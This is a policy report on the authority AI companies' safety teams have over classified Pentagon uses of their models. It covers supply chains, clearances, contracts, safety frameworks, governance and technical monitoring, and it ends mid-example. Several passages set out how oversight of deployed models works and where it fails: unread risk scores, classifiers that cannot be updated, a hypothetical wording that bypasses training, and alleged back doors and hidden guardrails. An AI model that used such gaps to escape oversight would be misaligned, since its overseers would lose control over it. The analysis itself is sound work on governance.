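# What authority AI companies' safety teams have over classified government uses of their models

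## Classified deployments and the four powers a safety team might have

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now supply those models to armed forces and intelligence agencies. In the United States, the main suppliers are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Their military customer is the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which a September 2025 executive order also named the Department of War. Part of this work runs on unclassified government systems and the rest on classified networks, which are government networks, separated from the public internet, where officials may handle secret information.

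A company's safety team tests models for dangerous behaviour, builds safeguards, and writes or applies the usage policy, the list of uses that customers agree to avoid. With a commercial product, these staff can see some of what customers do. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in Anthropic's lawsuit against the department, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. On a classified network, secrecy rules prevent most of these staff from seeing any of what customers do. Their remaining authority depends on where the company sits in the supply chain, who holds a clearance, and what the contract gives them.

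### From the developer to the operator

Several organizations handle a model before an intelligence analyst can use it. The developer trains it and may prepare a special version for national security customers. Anthropic's version is Claude Gov, which Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes as less prone to refuse work on classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. A cloud host then provides computers that the government has accredited for secret material. An integrator, a contractor that builds software for the government, connects the model to the agency's data and tools. The government controls the network the system runs on, and its own people, the operators, use the system.

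Under a deal Anthropic made in November 2024, Claude became available through a system that belonged to Palantir, a data-software company with many defence customers, and ran on Amazon's cloud, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). OODA Loop reported that the system was rated Impact Level 6, which allows information up to the Secret level. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and that the Department of War has used Claude Gov through partner platforms since March 2025. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier company to put models on the government's classified networks, and listed intelligence analysis and simulation among the uses.

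The department's classified systems are separate from GenAI.mil, its chatbot platform for unclassified work. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the two differ in suppliers, deployment methods and security levels. A model's availability on GenAI.mil is therefore no evidence of what the company's staff can see or change on a classified network.

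The chain matters for a safety team in two ways. First, the customer makes the last check before a model is used, however thoroughly the developer's safety staff tested it before handing it over. The court treated it as undisputed that Anthropic's role in deployment is limited to providing the model, either to the department or to a prime contractor (the firm that holds the contract with the government). Before a new Claude model goes into operational use, the cloud providers and the department run their own security tests and evaluations. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these, though it responds to the department's feedback.

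The other consequence is that the contractors who supplied Claude to classified users were the ones who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for military work. Anthropic may never have dealt with the analysts who use Claude or with their units. A company that sells directly to the department has fewer intermediaries between it and the people who use its model, but it still hands over the model for use on a network it does not run.

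### Who may look

US rules sort classified information by the harm that a leak could cause. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 117.3 Acronyms and Definitions* defines information as Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. Some material, notably intelligence about sources and methods, carries further controls.

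A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company is eligible for access to classified information up to a given level. A personnel clearance is the same kind of finding about an individual. Clearance alone doesn't entitle a person to see a particular file. The person must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. The Code of Federal Regulations defines need to know as a determination, by someone who already holds the information, that the recipient requires it to perform tasks essential to a classified contract or program.

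The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* bars a company from applying for its own facility clearance. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, and no employee gets access to classified information until the government grants the clearance. The court found that Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic told the court that its personnel hold the clearances they need for classified work, but did not say how many of them are cleared.

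The number of cleared staff is probably small, at Anthropic and elsewhere, because federal rules limit it. *Contingent Offers on an Unawarded Contract*, a post on a recruitment blog for cleared workers, quotes the requirement that contractors limit their clearance requests to the "minimum number of employees and consultants necessary for operational efficiency". A company therefore clears people to do the work that the contract describes. An engineer who installs the model plainly qualifies, but a researcher who wants to check for misuse may not, unless the contract lists that as a task. The rules also allow a company, with the government's agreement, to exclude certain senior managers from classified information, so an executive with a say over a deal could lawfully know very little about what happens under it.

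### The July 2025 agreements

Claude was already on classified systems when the department made its first direct agreements with the frontier companies as a group. On 14 July 2025, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). Anthropic's award had a two-year term. The stated aim was to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps for a user.

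The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* gives more detail, drawing on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, that were released through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes that ranged from logistics and military intelligence to "warfighting". Under all four agreements, the companies would also give the department access to their best models, advice on its AI strategy and forecasts of the risks future models might bring. In return, the department could give them test data and briefings on operational missions and threats.

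That exchange gave only a limited view of classified use. In a briefing, the department tells a company's staff what it chooses to about a mission, so that they can build something suited to it. The staff can't read what operators later ask the model to do. Some of the briefings also took place in classified settings, so only people with clearances could attend those.

CDAO did not name the legal form of the awards, citing only its own acquisition authority. The prototype language fits an "other transaction agreement", a flexible kind of defence contract that the department uses heavily for such projects. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes these agreements as legally binding but exempt from many procurement laws, including rules on competition and pricing. National security requirements still apply, so using this kind of contract does not relax the clearance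 rules.

An ordinary federal contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation and its standard terms. In an other transaction agreement, the two sides instead negotiate terms from a "blank sheet of paper," according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress. The department values this as a way to attract firms that would otherwise avoid government work, and its spending commitments under such agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. GAO also warned that using these agreements could reduce accountability and transparency.

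No standard clause prevents a company from asking for limits on use, reports, or even a role in monitoring, but no standard clause provides them if the negotiators leave them out. The parties can amend a prototype agreement before production begins. If the prototype succeeds, the department may move to production under a second agreement or a standard contract, in many cases without a new competition. Later versions of the July 2025 agreements added deliverables that the government has redacted. A safety team that secured limits in the first version may need to defend them in each later one.

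### Four powers

When people say a company does or does not "control" how the military uses its model, they may mean any of four different powers.

The power to approve a deal covers whether the company signs and on what terms. It applies again when the company renews or amends the contract or offers the customer a new model, but it does not include approving each operation. Anthropic told the court that its usage policy gave it no special ability to oversee or second-guess military judgments.

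Seeing the use is the power to find out what operators ask of the model and what it returns. The safety team might read the exchanges themselves, or get only less detailed information, such as a count of flagged requests or a periodic report from the customer.

The power to block or alter the model's behaviour covers anything that changes what the operator gets. Before delivering a model, developers can train it to refuse certain requests. They can also add classifiers, separate programs that score or stop inputs and outputs by category of risk. If someone else runs the network, the company needs their cooperation to make changes after delivery.

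Withdrawing is the power to stop supplying the customer, whether by terminating the contract, declining to deliver the next model or switching off a service. This power is weaker when the customer can easily replace the model. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that the priority was to have several, Vincent reported. The more models the department can use, the less any one company's withdrawal will disrupt its work.

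A safety team can have one of these powers without the others. Suppose an intelligence analyst gives a model several thousand intercepted messages and asks for a summary. Anthropic's terms for government users allowed the analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence and prohibited mass surveillance of Americans. Whether this request broke those terms would depend on whose messages they were and how the agency obtained them. The company's approval of the contract does not establish that this request is allowed, and staff who cannot see the request will not know to ask.

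Seeing the request might not be enough either, because the messages may not reveal who the targets were or what legal authority covered the collection. Those records are in the agency's files. This also makes blocking difficult. A model trained to refuse only forbidden requests would have to judge from little more than the text of the messages, and one that refused to summarise any intercepts would be useless for the permitted work. Withdrawal would take the tool away from every analyst, including those who kept to the terms, so the company would want good grounds first and would need some source of information to establish them. An engineer with a clearance, sitting beside the analyst, might be able to read every message but have no authority to change the model or end the contract.

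A similar gap has already appeared in public. Amodei had the authority to refuse the department's contract terms, and he did. But according to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked him whether the military had used his company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

A right to object therefore seems almost useless to a safety team that cannot find out when to use it, or cannot act once it has found out. A written limit can still do some good, because the department's own lawyers and commanders may hold their users to it. But the safety team is then relying on the customer's restraint rather than exercising a power of its own.

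The main dates, up to December 2026:

- 2024: US defence and intelligence agencies begin using Claude, and Palantir offers it on a Secret-level system.
- July 2025: The department signs prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- First half of 2026: The department requires "any lawful use" terms, Anthropic keeps two restrictions and by early March the department has banned it as a supply chain risk; OpenAI, xAI and Google agree to supply classified networks.
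- August 2026: A federal court in California rules the ban unlawful.
- September 2026: Michael puts the shift of classified work away from Anthropic at about 90%; an appeals court upholds a separate exclusion of Claude in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

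## Who inside the company can approve or refuse a government use

Safety staff at the frontier companies have their strongest authority over whether a model is released. Written rules set out who tests a new model, who assesses the results and who can withhold it. Whether a particular customer should use the model for a particular purpose is a separate decision, which senior executives have made for classified government work.

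### Reviewing a model and reviewing a use

The main written rules are the companies' frontier safety frameworks, published protocols for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, compares twelve of them, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Under most of them, the company picks a few abilities that could lead to mass harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It then tests new models and holds back any that cross a threshold before adequate safeguards are ready.

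A review of a customer's use would start with who the customer is, what legal authority it has, what data it will put in and what it will do with the output. Capability tests don't cover these facts, so a model that passes every test could still be used to summarise intercepted messages for an unlawful surveillance programme.

In the versions that METR compared, the companies' lists of dangers also left out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two uses in dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's framework covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber operations and automated AI research, and OpenAI's list was similar. Google added harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend. xAI named malicious use and loss of control.

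The frameworks have some legal force. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. But the thresholds the law requires concern catastrophic risk, so a company could meet them all and still supply a model for domestic surveillance.

### What the frameworks give safety staff

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July 2026, gives the final decision on developing or deploying models to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together. Company experts write a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of the models and the safeguards in place. The two officials then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans may go ahead. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them.

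The officer must also review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the Responsible Scaling Policy. A large defence agreement would presumably qualify, so this comes close to a safety review of the deal. But the policy addresses the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social effects. A contract to sort through Americans' location data could satisfy the Responsible Scaling Policy and still break the usage policy. The Responsible Scaling Policy also gives the officer no express power to stop a contract from being signed.

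The Risk Reports probably do not have to cover Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers. They must cover every publicly deployed model, plus any model used inside Anthropic that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models did. Claude Gov fits neither description well. Anthropic may include other models voluntarily. Much of its analysis of a public model would also apply to a closely related one, but would not account for Claude Gov's lower rate of refusals.

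The policy covers safeguards that change after release. Anthropic commits either to keep each safeguard described in a Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy changes to it, generally in a later report. It also promises to try hard to prevent lasting changes from significantly raising the risk. If the company relaxed a filter for a government customer, its staff might read about the change months later. The public might never read about it, because Anthropic can redact a report to comply with national security restrictions or contracts with third parties. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted version.

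Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, normally learn of these decisions after management has made them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that both must, however, approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies on marginal risk, the argument that other developers' models pose the danger anyway. Executives could similarly argue for a defence contract on the grounds that a rival will sign if they don't, but this wouldn't trigger the vote, which concerns a report on models. Since April 2026 the trust has also had the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) log of changes to the policy.

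Staff who suspect a breach of the policy can report it, anonymously or by name, and the board receives quarterly updates on such reports. This channel would help an employee who thought the company had skipped a required assessment, but it offers little to one who objects to a lawful mission, because the policy has no rules about missions.

Anthropic's policy lists the danger that AI systems with access to sensitive assets could carry out sabotage. For now, Anthropic places that danger mainly inside AI companies, but expects it may later apply to systems within government. The officer would then have a reason to examine whether a model in a military deployment was trustworthy, but would not review the mission itself.

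Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a Safety Advisory Group made up of company leaders recommends the safeguards that a model needs. "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group first reads the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then judges the remaining risk and tells leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

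OpenAI's rule is that it won't deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. The rule depends on what the model can do, not who the customer is, so on a plain reading it also applies to a government-only version. If OpenAI later removed a safeguard that the group had relied on, the group's advice would no longer fit the system in use, and the group would have good reason to review the system again. A particular mission would not be a reason for another review unless it changed the model or its safeguards.

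In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with risk tiers for cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) said the document described how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. In August OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and moved its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The company was also preparing a new version of the framework that month, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group is separate from the dissolved team, so its formal role may not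 have changed, but it depends on testing done by others.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. METR found that it includes conditions for halting both development and deployment. xAI's Risk Management Framework is looser, outlining thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". METR found conditions for halting deployment in it, but did not list xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development, or among those that specify when and how often they test. METR found some accountability measure in all twelve frameworks, including Google's and xAI's. But a measure that holds a company to its own capability thresholds doesn't give anyone the right to refuse a customer when the model is below those thresholds.

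The table applies the same questions to all four frameworks. The entries for Google and xAI are based on the versions METR compared in December 2025.

| Company | Does it reach a government-only model? | Does it reach safeguards changed after release? | Does it reach a particular mission? | Do safety staff decide or advise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Doubtful: Risk Reports must cover public models and some internal ones | Yes, but the company may report the change afterwards | No | The Responsible Scaling Officer decides on models jointly with the chief executive, and reviews major contracts |
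| OpenAI | Probably, if the model reaches the "High" threshold | Probably, if the change undercuts the earlier assessment | No | Advise; leadership decides |
| Google DeepMind | Probably, if the model reaches a critical capability level | Unclear | No | Unclear on models; on the classified deal, management overrode staff objections |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear |

### Who grants exceptions to the usage policy

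The companies address surveillance and weapons mainly in their usage policies, so the power to grant exceptions to those policies may matter more to a safety team than anything in the safety frameworks. Government customers already have different rules from the public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon's platform partners had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy and permitted offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. Somebody at Anthropic must have approved those differences, but the court did not identify who, and the Responsible Scaling Policy does not assign that task to anyone.

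Anthropic has been more open about exceptions to its technical safeguards. In October 2024, it described a planned process for adjusting them for selected partners. It would vet each partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use, to compensate for the looser safeguard. Its current Responsible Scaling Policy still lets it exempt trusted users from some classifiers. A government agency is an obvious candidate for an exemption, so the policy can give Anthropic a reason to relax a safeguard on government work as well as a reason to keep it.

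In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The court described this as a service problem that the company fixed, and did not mention a safety committee. Handling it that way seems reasonable for a health agency with an evident need, but the case doesn't show who would refuse a less sympathetic request.

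Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, declared to the court that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get authorisation for an exception to Anthropic's red lines. He treated this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any limit on operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself.

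If Michael's account is accurate, the phone call would have given Anthropic something close to power over individual missions, though only for uses the contract otherwise prohibited. That power would have been hard to use well, because whoever answered would have needed a clearance, enough facts to judge the request and the authority to decide on the spot.

Under their 2026 agreements, OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safeguards, whereas Google has promised to change its settings when the government asks, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. OpenAI's arrangement leaves the company a decision that safety staff can influence, while Google's engineers may have to carry out a change the government has already chosen.

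### How the companies decided in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, negotiated personally. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that he and Michael exchanged emails about the two remaining restrictions and traded draft contract language between 4 December 2025 and 4 March 2026. By then Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its other limits. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, was part of its delegation when Amodei met the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, on 24 February. On 4 March Michael thanked Amodei for quickly returning a draft and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

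Amodei's arguments reflect the safety team's work. He told the department that, based on its training and testing, Anthropic did not believe Claude was safe for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In an email of 15 January, he attributed the proposed limits to the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, which researchers had presumably supplied. Safety staff can therefore shape a refusal by producing evidence that persuades the chief executive, but their influence depends on whether the chief executive wants to use that evidence.

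Michael told the court that during a military operation, an Anthropic executive he did not name had made a comment to a software vendor questioning the use of the company's technology. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the law or morality. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to it. So even an executive's doubts became the company's position only if Amodei adopted them.

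*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's deal led to dissent among employees, customer boycotts of ChatGPT and the resignation of at least one senior employee soon after the company announced it. After this public pressure, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and announced that the company would renegotiate parts of it. His apology makes a thorough safety review before signing seem unlikely, though it does not rule one out.

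Google provides the best public example of an internal review that preceded a refusal. Early in 2026 it was taking part in a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology that turns spoken commands into instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. On 11 February it told the government that it would not continue, citing a lack of resources. Internal records that Bloomberg obtained showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm*. The records don't show whether the review caused the withdrawal, or whether the reviewers had a veto or could only advise someone who did.

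In late April Google amended an existing contract to put Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". On the same day, more than 600 employees delivered a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to reject the deal. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the number of signatures later reached about a thousand. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote publicly about spending two months trying to prevent the agreement. Turner objected that Google could not veto uses, had promised to modify safety filters at the government's request, and had accepted "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

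Turner evidently knew about the negotiations, but many colleagues did not. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said that Google never clearly told staff that it was negotiating the contract or had signed it. An internal memo on "responsible AI" and military partnerships did not explicitly mention the agreement. Safety staff can't assess a deal if they don't know it is coming, even if they have the formal right to.

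I think the nature of the two projects explains part of the difference.

The drone contest had one stated military purpose, which reviewers could judge before Google built anything. The classified agreement covered a general-purpose model and let the customer choose its purposes, so a reviewer would have had little to examine beyond the terms. The stakes had also changed, because by April the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing similar terms, while OpenAI and xAI had accepted them.

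Google's reviewers also had fewer company rules to cite than before. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, but it removed that pledge in February 2025. The signatories of the 2026 letter therefore had to argue for different rules, because they could no longer argue that a project broke the pledge.

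There is no public evidence that a safety committee at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI reviewed a classified deal before the company signed it. Such reviews may have happened, since companies rarely publish committee papers and Anthropic's policy calls for a review of major contracts. But the court's account of Anthropic's negotiations, the fullest available for any of the four companies, does not mention any role for the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust.

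### Who could overrule Anthropic's management

Anthropic is unusual in that an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can generally elect and remove a majority of its board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, describes this power, which comes from a special class of stock the Trust holds, Class T. The trustees don't vote on contracts, but if they thought a defence agreement reckless, they could press their directors to stop it and replace any who refused. The new majority could then instruct the chief executive or dismiss him.

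Just before the share sale closes, Anthropic will issue a single Class F share to a company that its seven co-founders own. Amodei is one of the seven, as is Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board. The share will carry 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one of the five classes of common stock is for sale. Public investors who disliked a military contract, or the refusal of one, could not outvote the founders.

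Employees other than the founders will receive Class E stock, which votes only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thought the trust looked more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Safety researchers would vote in the same class as other non-founder employees, and they have no separate say over who buys the model.

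The trust also lacked a board majority shortly before the filing. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), listed seven board seats in early October. The trust could fill four of them, but one of those was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. The chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie, so he would have decided the matter if the board had split evenly over a Pentagon contract at that point. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what would allow shareholders to dissolve the trust.

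Anthropic's directors have some room to refuse profitable work because the company is a public benefit corporation. They must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. They could cite that duty to justify either refusing a contract or accepting one that they believed would strengthen a democracy's defences.

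The trustees could not intervene in a government use without knowing about it. The Responsible Scaling Policy entitles them to regular briefings on Risk Reports, including model training, tests of capability and safeguards, but not on defence contracts or what customers do under them. Directors without security clearances also could not be told the classified details.

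## What the company can see and change once a model runs on a classified network

How engineers set up the model largely determines what a company can see of a military use and what it can change. A company can have one ability without the other. For example, a filter can block requests on a network that the company never sees.

### What remains of Claude's safeguards

Claude Gov is the best-documented case because Anthropic had to explain the system to two courts. In its August 2026 order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude: training that makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably, real-time safeguards, and a usage policy.

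Anthropic also studies commercial use after the fact. In a May 2025 report on one tier of its safeguards, it listed offline monitoring, threat intelligence and rapid response alongside real-time classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the company regularly updates its usage policy and classifiers to reflect how people use its models. When staff notice a new kind of misuse, they can build a better filter for it.

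Claude Gov's monitoring safeguard records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the safeguard cannot block a prompt or affect the model's behaviour. The court did not say who reads the scores. The department or the contractor that runs the platform presumably could, but there is no public evidence that anyone reviews them or acts on a high one. The court called the usage policy for the department's work "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot enforce the policy by technical means and cannot directly see how the department uses the model.

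Training is the one safeguard that still works after delivery. If Anthropic has trained Claude Gov to refuse a certain request, the model should refuse it on a classified network even with nobody from the company present. Anthropic wrote in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the D.C. Circuit in April, that it can influence the department's use of its models "only prior to operational deployment". Training gives the company real control, though that control is weaker when a model is built to refuse less, and Anthropic has to train the model without knowing what users will ask. According to *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, Anthropic put these models through the same safety testing as its others. The tests show how the models behave in a laboratory, but the company gets no regular evidence from the field to compare with the results.

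The court found that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the copy of Claude the department runs, and that a deployed Claude model is static, meaning that it does not change on its own. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, whereas conventional software can take a small update. The new model then has to pass tests by the cloud providers and the department, which give it realistic prompts and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people.

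Suppose researchers discover that a certain wording gets Claude to ignore part of its training. On the commercial service, Anthropic could add a classifier to catch that wording while it works on a better model. The copy on the classified network would keep the flaw until the department accepted a replacement, and Anthropic could not check whether anyone there had exploited it.

### The government's claim of a back door

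The department had initially given a very different account. In the memorandum behind the supply chain risk designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if the company felt that someone had crossed its red lines. He also warned of hidden back doors, and of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. If he had been right, Anthropic's safety staff would have had a great deal of power over classified use, although to exercise it they would also have needed to see how the model was being used.

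The government did not explain in its record how Anthropic could do any of this. Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. In its brief, Anthropic wrote that it had "no back door or remote kill switch" and that its staff could not log in to a department system to modify a running model. Michael responded in the D.C. case with a further declaration listing ways Anthropic could supposedly affect its models before and after delivery, and he mentioned cleared Anthropic engineers. The company replied that such engineers could reach a deployed model only if the department let them in, and that they would work under the department's supervision.

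The government was still warning in May that Anthropic might "pull the plug" because of its views on AI safety, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that, in the case before it, the government no longer claimed to have any evidence that Anthropic could disrupt a deployed model, and treated this as a concession that the risk was "entirely unfounded".

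The court reached that finding without a trial, and Anthropic had a reason to play down its control, since the government was treating control as a threat. But the department operates the systems and had a strong reason to contradict the declarations. It did not, which is fairly strong evidence that they are accurate. Anthropic limited its claim to "existing arrangements", and a different contract could give a company more access, since nothing about language models prevents a customer from sharing its logs.

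After the government dropped the back-door claim, it argued that Anthropic might tamper with a model before delivery. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, described the concern at the summary judgment hearing as "undisclosed guardrails" that would carry out the company's private view of morality. This argument did not persuade the court either. The department tests each model in the scenarios where it intends to use it, and decides when to install a new one. It had also audited the Anthropic technology it already had and did not claim to have found wrongdoing.

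The argument still causes trouble for safety teams, because shaping a model before delivery is the only technical control Anthropic has left. If researchers train a refusal into a government model and don't mention it, the customer can call it sabotage. Telling the customer may not be enough. In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate exclusion of Claude. The majority held that a company could "manipulate" a system under the relevant law without any bad motive, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case.

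### OpenAI's cloud-only design

OpenAI says it has kept much more control. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published the day after the deal and then updated, set out three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. OpenAI said it would enforce them partly through the design of the system. The model would run only in the cloud, behind a safety stack that OpenAI operates, and not on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as the one aboard a drone. OpenAI wrote that this design would let it "independently verify" that nobody had crossed its red lines, including by "running and updating classifiers".

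OpenAI said that other AI companies, by contrast, had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. The California court described a press article that claimed to publish a memo to staff in which Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, and neither has published the technical details an outsider would need to judge which is right.

Keeping a model in the cloud helps because OpenAI could in principle monitor and update it on a central server, whereas it would lose track of a copy on a drone with no connection. OpenAI also argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. That is probably true of a weapon that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, but a model on a server can help at an earlier stage, for example by suggesting targets. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported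 in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran for purposes including "target identification". A cloud-only rule does not show whether an officer examined such suggestions carefully or just accepted them.

On a classified network, "cloud" means servers inside the government's separate system, so OpenAI cannot monitor them from its ordinary offices. OpenAI's statement does not address some practical questions that the company would need answered to verify independently that its red lines are being followed.

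When a classifier flags a prompt, a reviewer must read the prompt to judge whether the alert is real. If the prompt contains secret material, the reviewer needs a clearance at the right level and a need to know, and probably has to work in a secure room. That level is high for some systems. A person familiar with Claude Gov said it could operate in top secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). OpenAI says that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop", but does not say whether they will read alerts.

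A log that quotes a secret prompt is itself secret, so it would presumably stay on the government's network. The department might let OpenAI take a count of flagged prompts off the network. The safety team could see from a sudden rise in that count that something had changed, but not whether anyone had broken the terms. If the department controls the storage, it may also be able to decide how long to keep the logs and who can search them, even though OpenAI would be using them to check the department's conduct.

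The question of who approves updates is harder still. OpenAI engineers would normally write a new classifier on an unclassified system, and someone would then have to transfer it to the classified one. The owner of a secure network has good reason to inspect any incoming software. If the department can refuse an update, OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safety stack covers only what it offers to install. If OpenAI can install updates without permission, it can change how the system behaves during an operation, which is what the department accused Anthropic of being able to do. It would be surprising if the department had granted OpenAI that power in the same week.

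Engineers also improve classifiers by studying the cases that earlier versions got wrong. Here those cases would be classified prompts, so OpenAI would need cleared staff to do this work inside the network, or it would have to guess at the errors from outside.

Outsiders can check little of the design. The contract clauses OpenAI published concern permitted uses, and none mentions classifiers, alerts or a cloud-only rule. The Intercept obtained an amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February, with a section called "System Oversight", but the government had blacked out the whole section. Its existence supports OpenAI's claim that the two sides agreed something about oversight, but readers can't tell from the title who oversees whom. The papers released for Google and xAI had no such section. That is weak evidence that the companies differ, because The Intercept was still waiting for the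 documents on their classified deployments.

The Intercept also received two documents in which the department asked OpenAI to minimise the model's refusals. OpenAI and the department said these were drafts released by mistake, and that the final contract had no such provision. Before the deal, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users for their unclassified work with the Pentagon. OpenAI later said it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" for national security work. Both statements can be true if the guardrails it agreed to lift were not key ones, but OpenAI did not say which ones it considers key.

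### One prompt under three arrangements

An analyst might upload a month of phone-location records that an agency bought from a data broker, then ask the model which phones were near a certain building on three dates and where each of those phones is at night.

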